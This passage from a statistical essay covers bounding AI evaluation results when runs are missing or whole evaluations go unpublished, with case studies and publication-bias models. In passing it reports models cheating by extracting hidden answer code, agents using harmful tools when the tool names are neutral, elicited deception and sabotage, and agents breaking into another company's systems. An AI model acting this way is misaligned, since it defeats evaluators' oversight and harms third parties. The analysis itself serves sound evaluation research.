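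Aronow and Lee proposed a similar limit in 2013 for samples in which nobody knows each member's chance of selection. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, describe the method. Each observed case gets a weight, which should be larger if the case was less likely to enter the sample. The analyst assumes only that the largest weight is at most γ times the smallest, and then finds the weights that give the highest and lowest averages. For pass/fail runs with γ = 3, the highest failure rate comes from giving every failure three times the weight of a pass:

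(16 × 3) / (16 × 3 + 784) = 5.8%

Giving every pass three times the weight of a failure produces the lowest failure rate, 0.7%. The limit γ therefore has the same effect as letting λ vary between 1/3 and 3, although γ applies to each run's chance of being reported, while λ compares the average chances for passes and failures. The 0.7% lower bound is below 1.6% because Aronow and Lee's method doesn't use the start count.

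**Known totals.** In *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*, Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that Aronow and Lee's bounds are often implausibly wide. They narrowed them using facts about the whole population, such as the response rate and the averages of known characteristics. They were working with UK Biobank, a health study of over 500,000 volunteers that has no individual data on the people who did not take part.

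The same approach works for an evaluation. If every run had at least a 50% chance of being reported, each reported run represents between one and two of the runs started. Without a start count, p could be from 1.0% to 3.9%. If the runs represented must add up to 1,000, the 16 reported failures represent between 16 and 32 runs, and the range for p narrows to 1.6% to 3.2%.

Totals for separate groups can narrow the range further. In the earlier example with server load, 12 reported failures and five missing runs mean at most 17 failures in quiet hours, and the four reported failures in busy hours mean at most eight there. The total is at most 25, which lowers the upper bound to 2.5%. Unlike the earlier calculation with these numbers, this one doesn't assume that server load has no effect on outcomes.

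However, the strongest assumption in the table is that every run has at least a 50% chance of being reported. It fails if an evaluator withholds two thirds of failures. It also fails in the first section's example, where the time limit removed 60% of the long runs regardless of how they would have ended.

Outcomes can be missing for a mixture of reasons, and Rubinstein and colleagues assume a limit on how many are missing for reasons related to the outcome itself. Their example is a trial of an antipsychotic drug that may raise the risk of diabetes. Some patients drop out because they move away, and others because of side effects that may also affect their diabetes risk. The researchers may not know which patients left for which reason, but they may be able to estimate how many left because of side effects.

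Let s be the share of all started runs that are missing for such informative reasons, and r* their failure rate. If the other missing runs fail as often as the reported ones, then

p = q + s(r* − q)

If 50 of the 200 missing runs are informative, then s, the share of all runs that are informatively missing, is 5%. The other 150 contain three failures on average, at the reported rate of 2%. Counting the 50 first as passes and then as failures gives a total of 19 to 69 failures, or 1.9% to 6.9% of all runs. This range is now 5 points wide, which equals s.

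This assumption is most useful when the evaluator has logs. The AISI study of 23 models lost about 6% of its runs, so the worst-case bounds on its 21% failure rate are about 6 percentage points apart. Over 95% of the errors came from external infrastructure. If only the remaining lost runs were informative, s is at most about 0.3%, and the true rate is within about a quarter of a percentage point of the reported one. Sorting the errors by cause is the weak step, because even an outage can be informative if it interrupts more long runs than short ones.

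Aronow and Lee's extreme weights often imply a strange distribution of scores, with a sudden jump at one score. Miratrix and colleagues rule out such distributions by assuming, for example, that the true one is symmetric. They used 847 mathematics scores from students in Chile's Aymara indigenous minority to estimate the average if all Aymara students had taken the test. The observed average was 502. With γ = 9, the range for the estimated average is 410 to 591 without a shape assumption and 426 to 578 if the distribution is symmetric. Log-concavity, a weaker condition that allows lopsided distributions with a single peak, gives 414 to 589.

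An evaluator could use this method for benchmark scores out of 100. It helps little with pass/fail results, and Miratrix and colleagues note that plausible shape assumptions are less common for such outcomes.

Kline and Masten (2025), in *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis*, directly limit how much the observed and missing outcomes can differ. They developed the method for experiments, where each person's outcome under the treatment they did not receive is missing. For an evaluation, the analyst would assume that the failure rates of reported and unreported runs differ by at most K. If K is 5 percentage points, the 200 missing runs fail at most 7% of the time, and the true failure rate p is at most 3.0%.

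An analyst can also use this approach to choose K if the selection was random. Suppose that human graders had time for only 800 of the 1,000 runs and the evaluator picked those 800 at random. Random selection makes a large difference in failure rate between the graded and ungraded runs unlikely. For every possible set of results for the ungraded runs, the analyst can calculate how often a random draw would produce a difference greater than K. In this example, the difference would be at most about 6.4 percentage points in at least 95% of draws, whichever set was the true one. Setting K to 6.4 points gives an upper bound on p of about 3.3%.

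No such calculation is possible for runs that crashed or that a company withheld, because nobody knows the probabilities involved. The analyst then also has to justify the value of K.

### Adding chance variation

The bounds of 1.6% and 21.6% are exact for the 1,000 runs that the evaluator started. Users usually want to know how often the system would fail in further runs of the same kind, and the bounds on that rate can only be estimated. In 2006, Vansteelandt and colleagues proposed calling the range due to missing data a region of ignorance, and the wider range that also accounts for chance variation a region of uncertainty.

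A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors beyond each bound. In the example, the standard errors are 0.40 percentage points at the lower bound and 1.30 at the upper, so the interval runs from 0.8% to 24.2%. If the evaluation were repeated many times, intervals made this way would contain the whole range between the true bounds about 95% of the time.

Imbens and Manski pointed out in 2004 that most users only need the interval to cover the true rate, not every rate it might be. When the range is wide, the true rate can't be near both ends. If it is at the upper end, the interval can realistically miss it only by stopping too low, so the whole 5% risk of error can be used at that end. This reduces the multiplier to about 1.645 and narrows the interval to 0.9% to 23.7%. When few runs are missing, the true rate is close to both bounds, and the multiplier has to rise back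 towards 1.96. Tudball and colleagues likewise note that their interval for the whole range is likely to be too wide for the true value alone.

With ten times as many runs and the same proportions, the interval would be 1.4% to 22.3%, still more than 20 points wide.

Chance matters more once an assumption has narrowed the range. With 16 failures in 800 reported runs, the one-sided 95% upper limit on q is about 3.0%. Applying λ = 3 to that limit gives a failure rate of about 8.5%, compared with 5.8% before allowing for chance, because the limit on λ multiplies the error in q as well as q.

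These calculations treat runs as independent. If the evaluator ran each task several times, results for the same task tend to be alike, and the true uncertainty is larger than they show. The analyst can instead use a bootstrap, by drawing tasks at random with replacement from the original set, recalculating both bounds, and repeating this thousands of times. The 2.5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 97.5th percentile of the upper bounds give a 95% interval.

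### Tipping points

Someone deciding whether to use a system may only need to know whether its failure rate is above or below a threshold. The analyst can then work backwards from the threshold to find the smallest value of a sensitivity parameter that would change the decision. This value is the tipping point, which economists often call a breakdown point.

Suppose that a buyer will accept a failure rate below 5%. The reported rate is 2%, and the decision changes if the 1,000 runs contained 50 failures, which means 34 among the 200 unreported runs. The same tipping point looks different in each parameter:

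| Sensitivity parameter | Tipping point |
|---|---|
| Failure rate among the unreported runs, r | 17% |
| Reporting ratio, λ | 2.6 |
| Selection odds ratio, θ | 10 |
| Share of the missing runs that are informative, if all of those failed | 15% |

The value for λ comes from dividing the odds at the threshold, 5/95, by the reported odds, 1/49.

Knowing the tipping point can spare the buyer from estimating λ exactly, although it doesn't determine λ's actual value. In the earlier crash example, λ was 1.36, well below the tipping point of 2.6. When that evaluator also withheld half of the surviving failures, λ rose to 2.71, enough to reverse the decision. The buyer therefore has the easier task of judging whether the evaluator might have withheld failures on that scale.

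Allowing for chance lowers the tipping point to a λ of about 1.7 if the buyer wants the 95% upper limit to be below 5%. Dorn and Yap (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators*, report both kinds of tipping point in a study of whether larger town councils in Bavaria spend more. Councils get more seats once a municipality passes a certain size, and about 11% of the enlarged councils near the cutoff may be there because of manipulation. The estimated effect could be zero if hidden variables changed the odds of manipulation by a factor of 2.71, but a factor of 2.1 is enough for the confidence interval to include zero.

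If runs are selected at random, an evaluator can convert a tipping point into a probability. In an example with ten units, Kline and Masten conclude that an average effect is not negative as long as the groups differ by no more than 12.9 on the outcome scale. Random assignment had at least a 65% chance of producing groups that similar. If an evaluator had chosen at random which 800 runs to grade, the 15-point difference needed to reach the 5% threshold would be extremely unlikely.

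### Bounds in AI studies

Several AI studies from 2026 counted their missing outcomes in more than one way. The simplest example is *The Organization of Inference* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026), which tested whether coding agents do better if they plan before starting work. One set of experiments was missing one outcome out of 1,200, and the researchers checked that every result held whether they counted the missing outcome as a success or a failure. The missing run was one of 240 in its group, so the group's success rate is either 45.4% or 45.8%.

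Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, had more to account for. They studied a benchmark that offers agents harmful tools with names such as "DNSPoisoning", and replaced these with neutral names such as "DNSConfiguration". With the neutral names, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 used the harmful tool without refusing in 34.1% of runs, up from 20.9%. But 4.1% of the runs with the original names and 5.9% of those with neutral names had produced no usable result. The researchers calculated the increase under three rules:

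- Dropping the lost runs gives an increase of 13.2 points.
- Counting them all as runs without an attack gives 12.0 points.
- Counting them all as attacks gives 13.9 points.

The three results are close partly because each rule treats both sets of runs alike. In the worst case, where all the lost runs were attacks under the original names and harmless under the neutral ones, the increase would fall to about 8.0 points. In the opposite case, it would be about 18.0 points. For these runs, the attack rate is therefore higher under neutral names whatever the lost runs were, but the size of the increase is less certain than the three close results suggest.

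A large effect can survive much more missing data. In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested whether language models act on what they know about their own weaknesses. In subjects where they were weak, the models went ahead and answered 60.0% of task components incorrectly. When an outside system decided which components a model had to hand over, the figure was 14.3%. Wang's software could not interpret 5.9% of responses across all the experiments, with a range of 0% to 16%. If 16% of the outcomes were missing in both conditions and all of them went against the finding, the rate would still fall from 50.4% to 28.0%.

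*Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) reports worst-case bounds alongside its main result. Fig is a system that modifies text games to give models a chance to engage in a particular behaviour, such as deception or sabotage. Five models attempted the target behaviour in 45.2% of episodes on average, based on 2,687 labels from 3,060 episodes. The researchers treated errors, refusals, unfinished games and unclear evidence as missing. The average is 40.6% if every missing label is counted as no attempt, and 53.8% if every one is counted as an attempt.

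This range is 13.2 points wide, more than the 12.2% of labels that are missing, because the average gives equal weight to six behaviours with different amounts of missing data. Sabotage is missing 5% of its labels, and covert coordination between players is missing 27%. The bounds can't account for runs that nobody scheduled. The researchers left Claude models out of the experiment because of refusals, so the range applies only to the other five models.

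Gu and colleagues also compared the modified games with the originals and found that attempts rose by 10.9 points. The increase would be 1.5 points if every missing label went against this result, and 16.4 if every one supported it. The researchers point out that the increase is positive even in the worst case. This holds for the episodes they ran, but the confidence interval around the 10.9 points already extends about 7 points either way, without accounting for the missing labels. An interval that allowed for both chance and missing labels would almost certainly include zero.

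Missing runs could reverse one result in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026). Xiao and Yu gave ten models a search tool and a question about a fictional world, and varied whether the first search result supported the wrong answer or the right one. Each model faced 200 worlds in both orders. In the 135 complete pairs for Claude Fable 5, the model gave the wrong answer 9.6 percentage points more often when the misleading document came first. The other 65 pairs were incomplete because the model returned empty responses in 40 runs with the misleading document first and 34 with it second. Depending on what those responses would have been, the effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points.

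The 37-point width is the sum of the two missing shares, 20% and 17%. The effects for the other models barely changed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was missing three responses, and its effect of 21.3 points has a range of 20.0 to 21.5. Xiao and Yu describe the direction of Fable's effect as uncertain. They excluded Fable from another comparison, in which it had lost 63 runs in one condition and 31 in the other.

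They also accounted for both missing data and chance, using a method that other researchers could copy. For each finding, they repeated the significance test for every possible way of filling in the missing results. All nine effects of document order that they had detected in the other models remained significant. The weakest result in another experiment, which tested whether failed earlier work keeps a model on the wrong track, also remained significant, even when they filled in the missing runs as unfavourably as possible.

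METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, got a much wider spread of results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

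| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR saw what the model did, so the outcomes are not missing in the usual sense, but nobody observed whether the model could have completed those tasks honestly. The estimates in the first and last rows, which assume the two extreme answers, differ by a factor of more than 20. Unlike a failure rate, which can't go above 100%, a time horizon has no maximum, so a few runs on the longest tasks can change it enormously. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of those tasks.

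Even 11.3 hours is not a strict lower bound, because cheating that METR did not detect still counts as success. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

### Whether bounds are too wide to be useful

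Critics usually object that worst-case bounds are too wide to guide a decision. Rubinstein and colleagues agree that they often are when many outcomes are missing, and Dorn and Yap found the worst-case bounds in their Bavarian study highly uninformative. A buyer can't tell from a range of 1.6% to 21.6% whether a system meets a 5% threshold.

The buyer can't learn that from a single figure of 2% either, unless there is reason to believe that the missing runs failed as often as the reported ones.

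Analysts can also use bounds that lie between a single estimate and the worst case. Dorn and Yap vary one parameter to move continuously from the usual point estimate to Manski's bounds. With a modest restriction on manipulation, their bounds were much narrower than the worst case. An evaluator can publish the upper bound for several limits on λ, so readers who disagree about λ can use the same analysis.

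Some decisions don't need a narrow range. If an evaluator reports 60 failures from 1,000 runs started, the failure rate is at least 6%, which exceeds a 5% limit whatever happened in the missing runs. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate in AISI's break-in test is concerning whether it is 92% or 100%.

The objection is strongest against claims that failures are rare. Missing runs could all be failures, so the worst-case upper bound is never lower than the share of runs missing. With a 5% threshold and a reported failure rate of 2%, an evaluator can leave out at most about 3% of its runs before the upper bound crosses the threshold. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs, the evaluator can leave out fewer than one run in 1,000, even if every reported run passed. Few evaluations of AI agents are missing so few runs, so such a claim will almost always depend on an assumption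 about the missing ones. The evaluator can avoid much of the problem by recovering lost outcomes, which narrows the range without any assumption about λ.

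## When whole evaluations go unpublished

Readers can calculate worst-case bounds on missing runs only if someone has published the evaluation and the number of runs started. But a company can run a whole evaluation and never mention it. Readers then usually don't know how many evaluations exist. The figures the company does publish may still be accurate for what they cover.

Suppose a company tests a model in five settings, with 1,000 runs in each, and finds failure rates of 1%, 1%, 2%, 8% and 13%. It publishes only the first three tests and reports every run in them. The reporting share π within those tests is 1, so the worst-case bounds have no width, and the average of 1.3% is correct for those three settings. The average over all five is 5%. Readers could not detect the difference from the published tests, because no runs are missing from them.

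*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a related case of non-disclosure. After Microsoft launched its Bing Chat assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes threatened them. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices behind them. The public knew about the problems only because users had encountered them.

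Researchers in medicine and the social sciences call the same problem publication bias. Their models treat a study much as earlier sections treated a run, with a chance of being published that depends on its result. The main difference is that a study's result is a number with a standard error instead of a pass or a fail. When there are many studies of one question, the pattern of the published numbers gives some information about the missing ones.

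### Hedges: publication in steps

A meta-analysis combines the results of separate studies. In the usual random-effects version, each study has its own true effect, drawn from a normal distribution around an overall average μ. Hedges (1992), in *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis*, added a step function for the probability of publication. The probability is constant within a range of p-values and jumps at a cutoff such as 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the true effect were zero.) If w is the publication probability and f is the distribution of all results, the published results follow

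published distribution = w × f / (average of w over all results)

Doubling every value of w leaves this distribution unchanged, so the analyst can estimate only the ratios between these values. They set w to 1 for one group of results, usually the significant ones, and estimate the other values relative to it.

Viechtbauer (2020) fits the model to ten studies. Three had significant results in the expected direction, six had non-significant results and one had a significant result in the opposite direction. Non-significant results were an estimated 0.028 times as likely to be published as significant results in the expected direction (95% interval 0 to 0.087). This means that significant results in the expected direction were about 36 times as likely to be published, though the interval includes any ratio above about 11.

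As in Diggle and Kenward's dropout model, the evidence for selection depends partly on assuming a normal distribution, so a non-normal distribution of results can look like selection. Even if the model is right, the data may contain little information about its parameters. *Infinite Diameter Confidence Sets in Hedges’ Publication Bias Model* (2019) proves that no method can guarantee a confidence set of finite size for them.

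### Copas: effect and precision

John Copas adapted the Heckman model, with studies in place of workers. Carpenter, Rücker and Schwarzer (2009), in *copas*, set out its two equations:

- Outcome equation: estimate = θ + √(τ² + σ²) × ε
- Publication equation: the study appears if γ0 + γ1/s + δ is above zero

θ is the average effect, τ² the variance of true effects between studies and σ² the study's own sampling variance, which the analyst estimates as s². A positive γ1 makes precise studies more likely to appear. As in the Heckman model, the errors ε and δ are normal with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, an imprecise study needs a luckily large estimate to appear, so small published studies show larger effects than big ones.

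This link between size and effect is the model's main evidence of selection. Using it requires assuming that small and large studies would show the same average effect if all were published. The data rarely determine γ0, γ1 and ρ together, so Carpenter and colleagues fit the model for many fixed pairs of γ0 and γ1. They then look for the mildest selection that leaves no more association between size and effect than chance would produce.

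Their example combines nine trials of giving phenobarbital to mothers before a preterm birth to prevent bleeding in the baby's brain. Assuming no selective publication, the treatment roughly halves the odds of bleeding (an odds ratio of 0.50). The association between trial size and effect disappears only if the least precise trial had about a 37% chance of being published. The odds ratio is then 0.83, with a 95% interval of 0.61 to 1.15, and the model implies about nine unpublished trials. The two largest trials, which were also of higher quality, found no benefit.

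The assumption that failure rates don't depend on a test's size is doubtful for AI evaluations. A test with 50 runs may be small because experts wrote long, difficult tasks for it, while a test with 10,000 runs may use short automated ones. Failure rates would then differ with size even if every company published all its results.

### Andrews and Kasy: ratios from repeated studies

*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, working paper 2017, article 2019) shows how to estimate relative publication probabilities without assuming a step function or any other particular shape. Its first method uses replications, in which researchers repeat a published study on a new sample from the same population.

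Without selection, the original and the replication are interchangeable. A significant original with a non-significant replication should be as common as the reverse. Suppose there would be 40 pairs of each sort, and journals publish every significant original but only one in ten of the others. The published record then contains 40 pairs of the first sort and four of the second, and their ratio recovers the tenfold preference. In general, for any two results a and b,

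(frequency of original b, replication a) / (frequency of original a, replication b) = w(b)/w(a)

The method requires that publication depend only on the original result. It fails if, for example, researchers publish mainly replications that contradict the original. Its estimates from large replication projects in experimental economics and psychology suggest that journals were over 30 times more likely to publish results significant at the 5% level than other results.

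The second method compares precise and imprecise studies, so it needs no replications. It assumes that the true effect is unrelated to the standard error and that publication depends only on the estimate divided by its standard error. Without selective publication, the results of imprecise studies should then look like those of precise ones with extra normal noise added. The method uses any departure from this pattern to estimate the relative publication probabilities. In studies of minimum wages, findings of a significant fall in employment were about three times as likely to be published as non-significant findings. In studies of deworming and children's weight, Andrews and Kasy could not rule out that there was no selection.

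Like λ, these ratios don't show how many results are missing. *Bayesian estimation of the number of unseen studies in a meta analysis* also assumes that every significant study is published and that each non-significant one is published with probability r, then examines how the estimated total changes with r. If three non-significant studies are published, the estimated number missing is about three at r = 0.5 and about 27 at r = 0.1.

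The replication method could work for AI evaluations. An outside team could rerun a company's published tests on the same model versions and count how many results change from meeting a safety threshold to missing it, and how many change the other way. If 20 tests met the threshold originally but not in the rerun, and five did the opposite, favourable results were about four times as likely to be published as unfavourable ones. The method requires that the company published some unfavourable results, and that enough results change between runs for the ratio to be unlikely to be due to chance.

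### Mathur and VanderWeele: varying the ratio

*Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta‐analyses* (Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) treats the ratio as a sensitivity parameter instead of estimating it. Its ratio, η, is the probability of publishing a favoured study, meaning one with a statistically significant result in the desired direction, divided by the probability of publishing any other study. η corresponds to λ, with studies in place of runs.

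The correction gives each published study outside the favoured group η times its usual weight. If every study estimates the same effect, the formula is

corrected average = (η·Y_N + Y_A) / (η·V_N + V_A)

V_A is the sum of 1/σ² over the favoured studies, and Y_A is the sum of each estimate divided by σ². V_N and Y_N are the same sums for the other studies. Setting the corrected average equal to a threshold t gives the tipping point:

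η = (t·V_A − Y_A) / (Y_N − t·V_N)

Suppose a company has published ten equally precise evaluations. Seven were favourable, with an average failure rate of 2%, and three were unfavourable, with an average of 8%. The plain average is 3.8%. If favourable evaluations are three times as likely to be published as unfavourable ones (η = 3), each unfavourable one counts three times and the average rises to 5.4%. The average reaches 5% at η = 2.3.

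The corrected average in this example can't exceed 8%, the average of the published unfavourable evaluations, however large η is. Mathur and VanderWeele call this limit the worst case, but that label assumes that the unpublished unfavourable evaluations resemble the published ones. A company that publishes mildly bad results and withholds terrible ones would violate this assumption.

The limit can still settle some disputes. In 75 studies of violent video games and aggression, the pooled correlation was 0.15. The 27 studies outside the favoured group had a pooled correlation of 0.08, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Under this model, no amount of publication bias could explain the whole association.

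Mathur and VanderWeele also estimated η in 58 large meta-analyses using a version of Hedges's model. The average was 1.17, with a 95% interval of 0.93 to 1.47, and they estimated that about 95% of the true values were below 3.5. Andrews and Kasy found a much higher ratio, over 30, for original experiments. One possible reason for the difference is that meta-analyses include results that papers report but do not emphasise. Mathur and VanderWeele have preliminary evidence for this explanation. Readers of AI evaluations may also find less selection in appendix tables than in the headline results of an announcement, although neither study tested this.

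### Copas and Jackson: a bound from the number unpublished

If readers know or can guess how many studies are missing, they can limit the bias without choosing η. Copas and Jackson (2004), in *A bound for publication bias based on the fraction of unpublished studies*, derived the largest possible bias when precise studies are at least as likely to be published as imprecise ones. Williamson and Gamble (2007), in *Application and investigation of a bound for outcome reporting bias*, write it for n published and m unpublished studies as

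|bias| ≤ (n + m)/n × φ(Φ⁻¹(n/(n + m))) × (sum of 1/σ) / (sum of 1/σ²)

The sums run over the published studies, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and Φ⁻¹ gives the point that has a given share of the area under that curve to its left. If all studies have the same σ, the last factor equals σ and the rest is the inverse Mills ratio M from the Heckman model. Under the worst selection, only results beyond a cutoff are published, and M is the distance between the average of those results and the overall average, in units of σ.

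For example, eight published evaluations might have an average failure rate of 2% and a σ of 2 percentage points, where σ includes both chance and real differences between evaluations. If two more evaluations are unpublished, M is 0.35 and the true average is at most 2 + 0.35 × 2 = 2.7%. This limit rises to 3.6% with eight unpublished and 5.5% with 72.

These limits are much tighter than the worst-case bounds for missing runs because they assume that results follow a normal distribution. In the example with five settings, a reader who sees 1%, 1% and 2% would estimate σ at about 0.6 points. Even if the reader knew that two tests were missing, the bound would put the average at no more than 1.7%, but the true average is 5%. The missing results were far outside the range of the published ones, and omitting them also made the estimate of σ too small. The analyst can enter a larger σ, but can't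 tell from the published results how large it should be.

The condition on precision can also fail. *Copas-Jackson-type bounds for publication bias over a general class of selection models* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the Copas model satisfies this condition, but that some models in which publication depends on statistical significance do not. The paper proposes a wider bound that covers both kinds of model and is calculated numerically.

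Williamson and Gamble applied the original bound to trials that probably measured an outcome but didn't report it, so m was roughly known. In one set of cancer trials, five trials reported deaths and four did not. The correction moved the odds ratio from 0.70 to 0.96, almost eliminating the apparent benefit. In an asthma example with 17 reporting trials and one missing, the odds ratio moved only from 0.28 to 0.32. In their simulations, the bound was approximate when there were few studies. With three small published trials and two suppressed ones, it usually overstated the bias but sometimes understated it substantially.

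### One published result per model

Most of these methods need many comparable studies. Mathur and VanderWeele note that models estimating the amount of selection may need considerably more than ten. To estimate η, they used only meta-analyses with at least 40 studies, including at least three in each group. Carpenter and colleagues report that the Copas model gave a usable summary in about 80% of 157 meta-analyses, each of which had between four and 66 studies. The Mathur and VanderWeele correction and the Copas and Jackson bound can work with fewer studies because the analyst supplies η or m.

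When a laboratory publishes only one safety result for each model, there is no distribution to compare with a normal curve and no range of precision. Mathur and VanderWeele's correction leaves a single favourable result unchanged at any η, because there is no unfavourable result to receive extra weight. Similarly, multiplying zero reported failures by λ still gives zero. The Copas and Jackson bound still gives a number, but its σ depends on how much the laboratory's other evaluations would have varied, which can't be estimated from one result.

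Pooling results across models increases the sample size, but the combined results no longer estimate a single model's failure rate. A company's successive models have different true failure rates, and the company may also change the tests and the number of runs from one model to the next. If newer models are safer and their evaluations are larger, small evaluations will show higher failure rates even when every evaluation is published. Pooling is more defensible if several outside teams run the same test on the same model, or if one laboratory publishes dozens of similar tests of that model.

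### The best of several private tests

A company may test several versions of a model and publish only the best score. Publication then depends on how a score ranks among the company's own tests, not on whether it crosses a fixed threshold, so exactly one score appears even if all the scores are bad.

Chance alone makes the best score too high. If N versions are equally good and their scores have independent normal errors with standard error s, the chance that all N errors, measured in standard errors, are below z is Φ(z) multiplied by itself N times. The expected best score is therefore

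true score + s × ∫ z · N · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

The integral is 0.56 for two versions and 1.54 for ten. The table applies this to a leaderboard where each score has a standard error of 11 points. The last column is for an 800-run safety test with a true failure rate of 2%, where the company publishes the version with the fewest failures.

| Versions tested | Expected gain in standard errors | Expected gain on the leaderboard | Expected published failure rate |
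|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 1.7% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 points | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 1.3% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 1.1% |

With ten versions, the company publishes all 800 runs of the chosen test, but these are only a tenth of the 8,000 runs it started. This has the same effect on the failure rate as a λ of about 1.6, although nobody removed any individual run.

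The versions usually differ in quality too, so part of the gain is real. If true quality and measurement error each have a standard deviation of 11 points across versions, the best of ten versions will score about 24 points above average, and about half of that gain would persist in a new test. A new test of the chosen version removes the bias, provided the company publishes the result whatever it is.

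In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They found that some companies could test many private versions at once without having to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025 they identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

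The researchers could not see the private scores, so they simulated the gain from testing several versions and publishing only the best score. In their summary, testing ten versions gains roughly 100 points, but in the detailed account, testing 20 gains about 50. These figures can't come from the same distribution of scores, because 20 tries should gain more than ten. If scores are normally distributed, the first figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

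Singh and colleagues also submitted models to the real arena. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. If the reported margins of about 20 points are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, so chance could easily produce a 17-point difference. But choosing the higher score would have gained four places without any improvement in the model. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If version scores are normally distributed, a 38-point gap between two of them is typical of a standard deviation of about 34 points. The expected gain from picking the best of ten versions would then be about 52 points. One pair is weak evidence, but this estimate is closer to the smaller simulated figure.

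The paper discloses that several of its researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The arena's operators replied that all companies were welcome to submit more models, and that one company's choice to run more tests did not mean they had treated another unfairly. Equal access would help with the ranking, but if every company published only the best of ten scores, every published score would still be too high.

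Singh and colleagues recommend that the arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Publishing just the number of versions tested would also help, because a reader who knows that number and the standard error can subtract the expected gain due to chance.

### Who can block an outside test

Independent evaluators have less reason to hide bad results, but they often depend on the system's developer for access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report before publication. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a notice of the same terms.

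In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about safety. It says the review did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

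METR's statement is good evidence that OpenAI did not alter the conclusions of this report. But it can't show how often companies block other reports, because readers see such statements only when a report is published.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss publication rules for evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They describe four levels of disclosure, which differ in what a reader could calculate:

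| What the evaluator publishes | What a reader can do about selection |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Cannot tell that an evaluation is missing |
| A statement that the assessment took place, with its purpose and dates | Count it among the unpublished evaluations, m |
| A summary of the scope, findings and limitations | Include its main findings, but not check the evidence for them |
| A detailed report with methods and evidence | Check the findings, and look for missing runs if the report gives the counts |

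The agreement may also contain an exit clause that lets the company block publication of the findings, as long as the evaluator can still disclose the assessment's purpose and dates. Charnock and colleagues note that such a clause could persuade more companies to take part but would keep adverse findings from the public. Readers could still count the assessments and consider what to infer about a blocked result from the company's silence.

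Companies' control over what outside investigators publish varies. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the independent groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. They published a detailed report, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. For METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied private information but had no right to approve the text. METR still removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

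Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least quarterly. Companies could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. A fixed schedule also addresses selection before testing starts. If a company decides each time whether to invite evaluators, it may invite them mainly when it expects good results. The unfavourable evaluations would then never take place, so none would be missing from the record.

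## How corrections fared when the missing results came to light

Analysts can rarely check whether a correction for missing results worked, because those results usually never come to light. Drug trials in the United States are an exception. A company that wants approval for a drug must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application, specify the analysis in advance, and report the results. Researchers can therefore apply a correction to the results published in journals and compare the corrected estimate with the FDA's fuller record.

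### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable. In the table, each trial counts as a run, and any trial the FDA did not judge positive counts as a failure.

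| FDA's verdict | Published | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 1 | 38 |
| Not positive | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| Total | 51 | 23 | 74 |

The true failure rate is 36/74, or 49%, but only 14/51, or 27%, among the published trials. Journals published 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others, so the reporting ratio λ is about 2.5. The odds of publication were 37 to 1 for positive trials and 14 to 22 for the others, so the selection odds ratio θ is about 58. θ is so high because only one positive trial went unpublished. If a journal had published that one too, θ would have been infinite, while λ would have risen only to 2.6.

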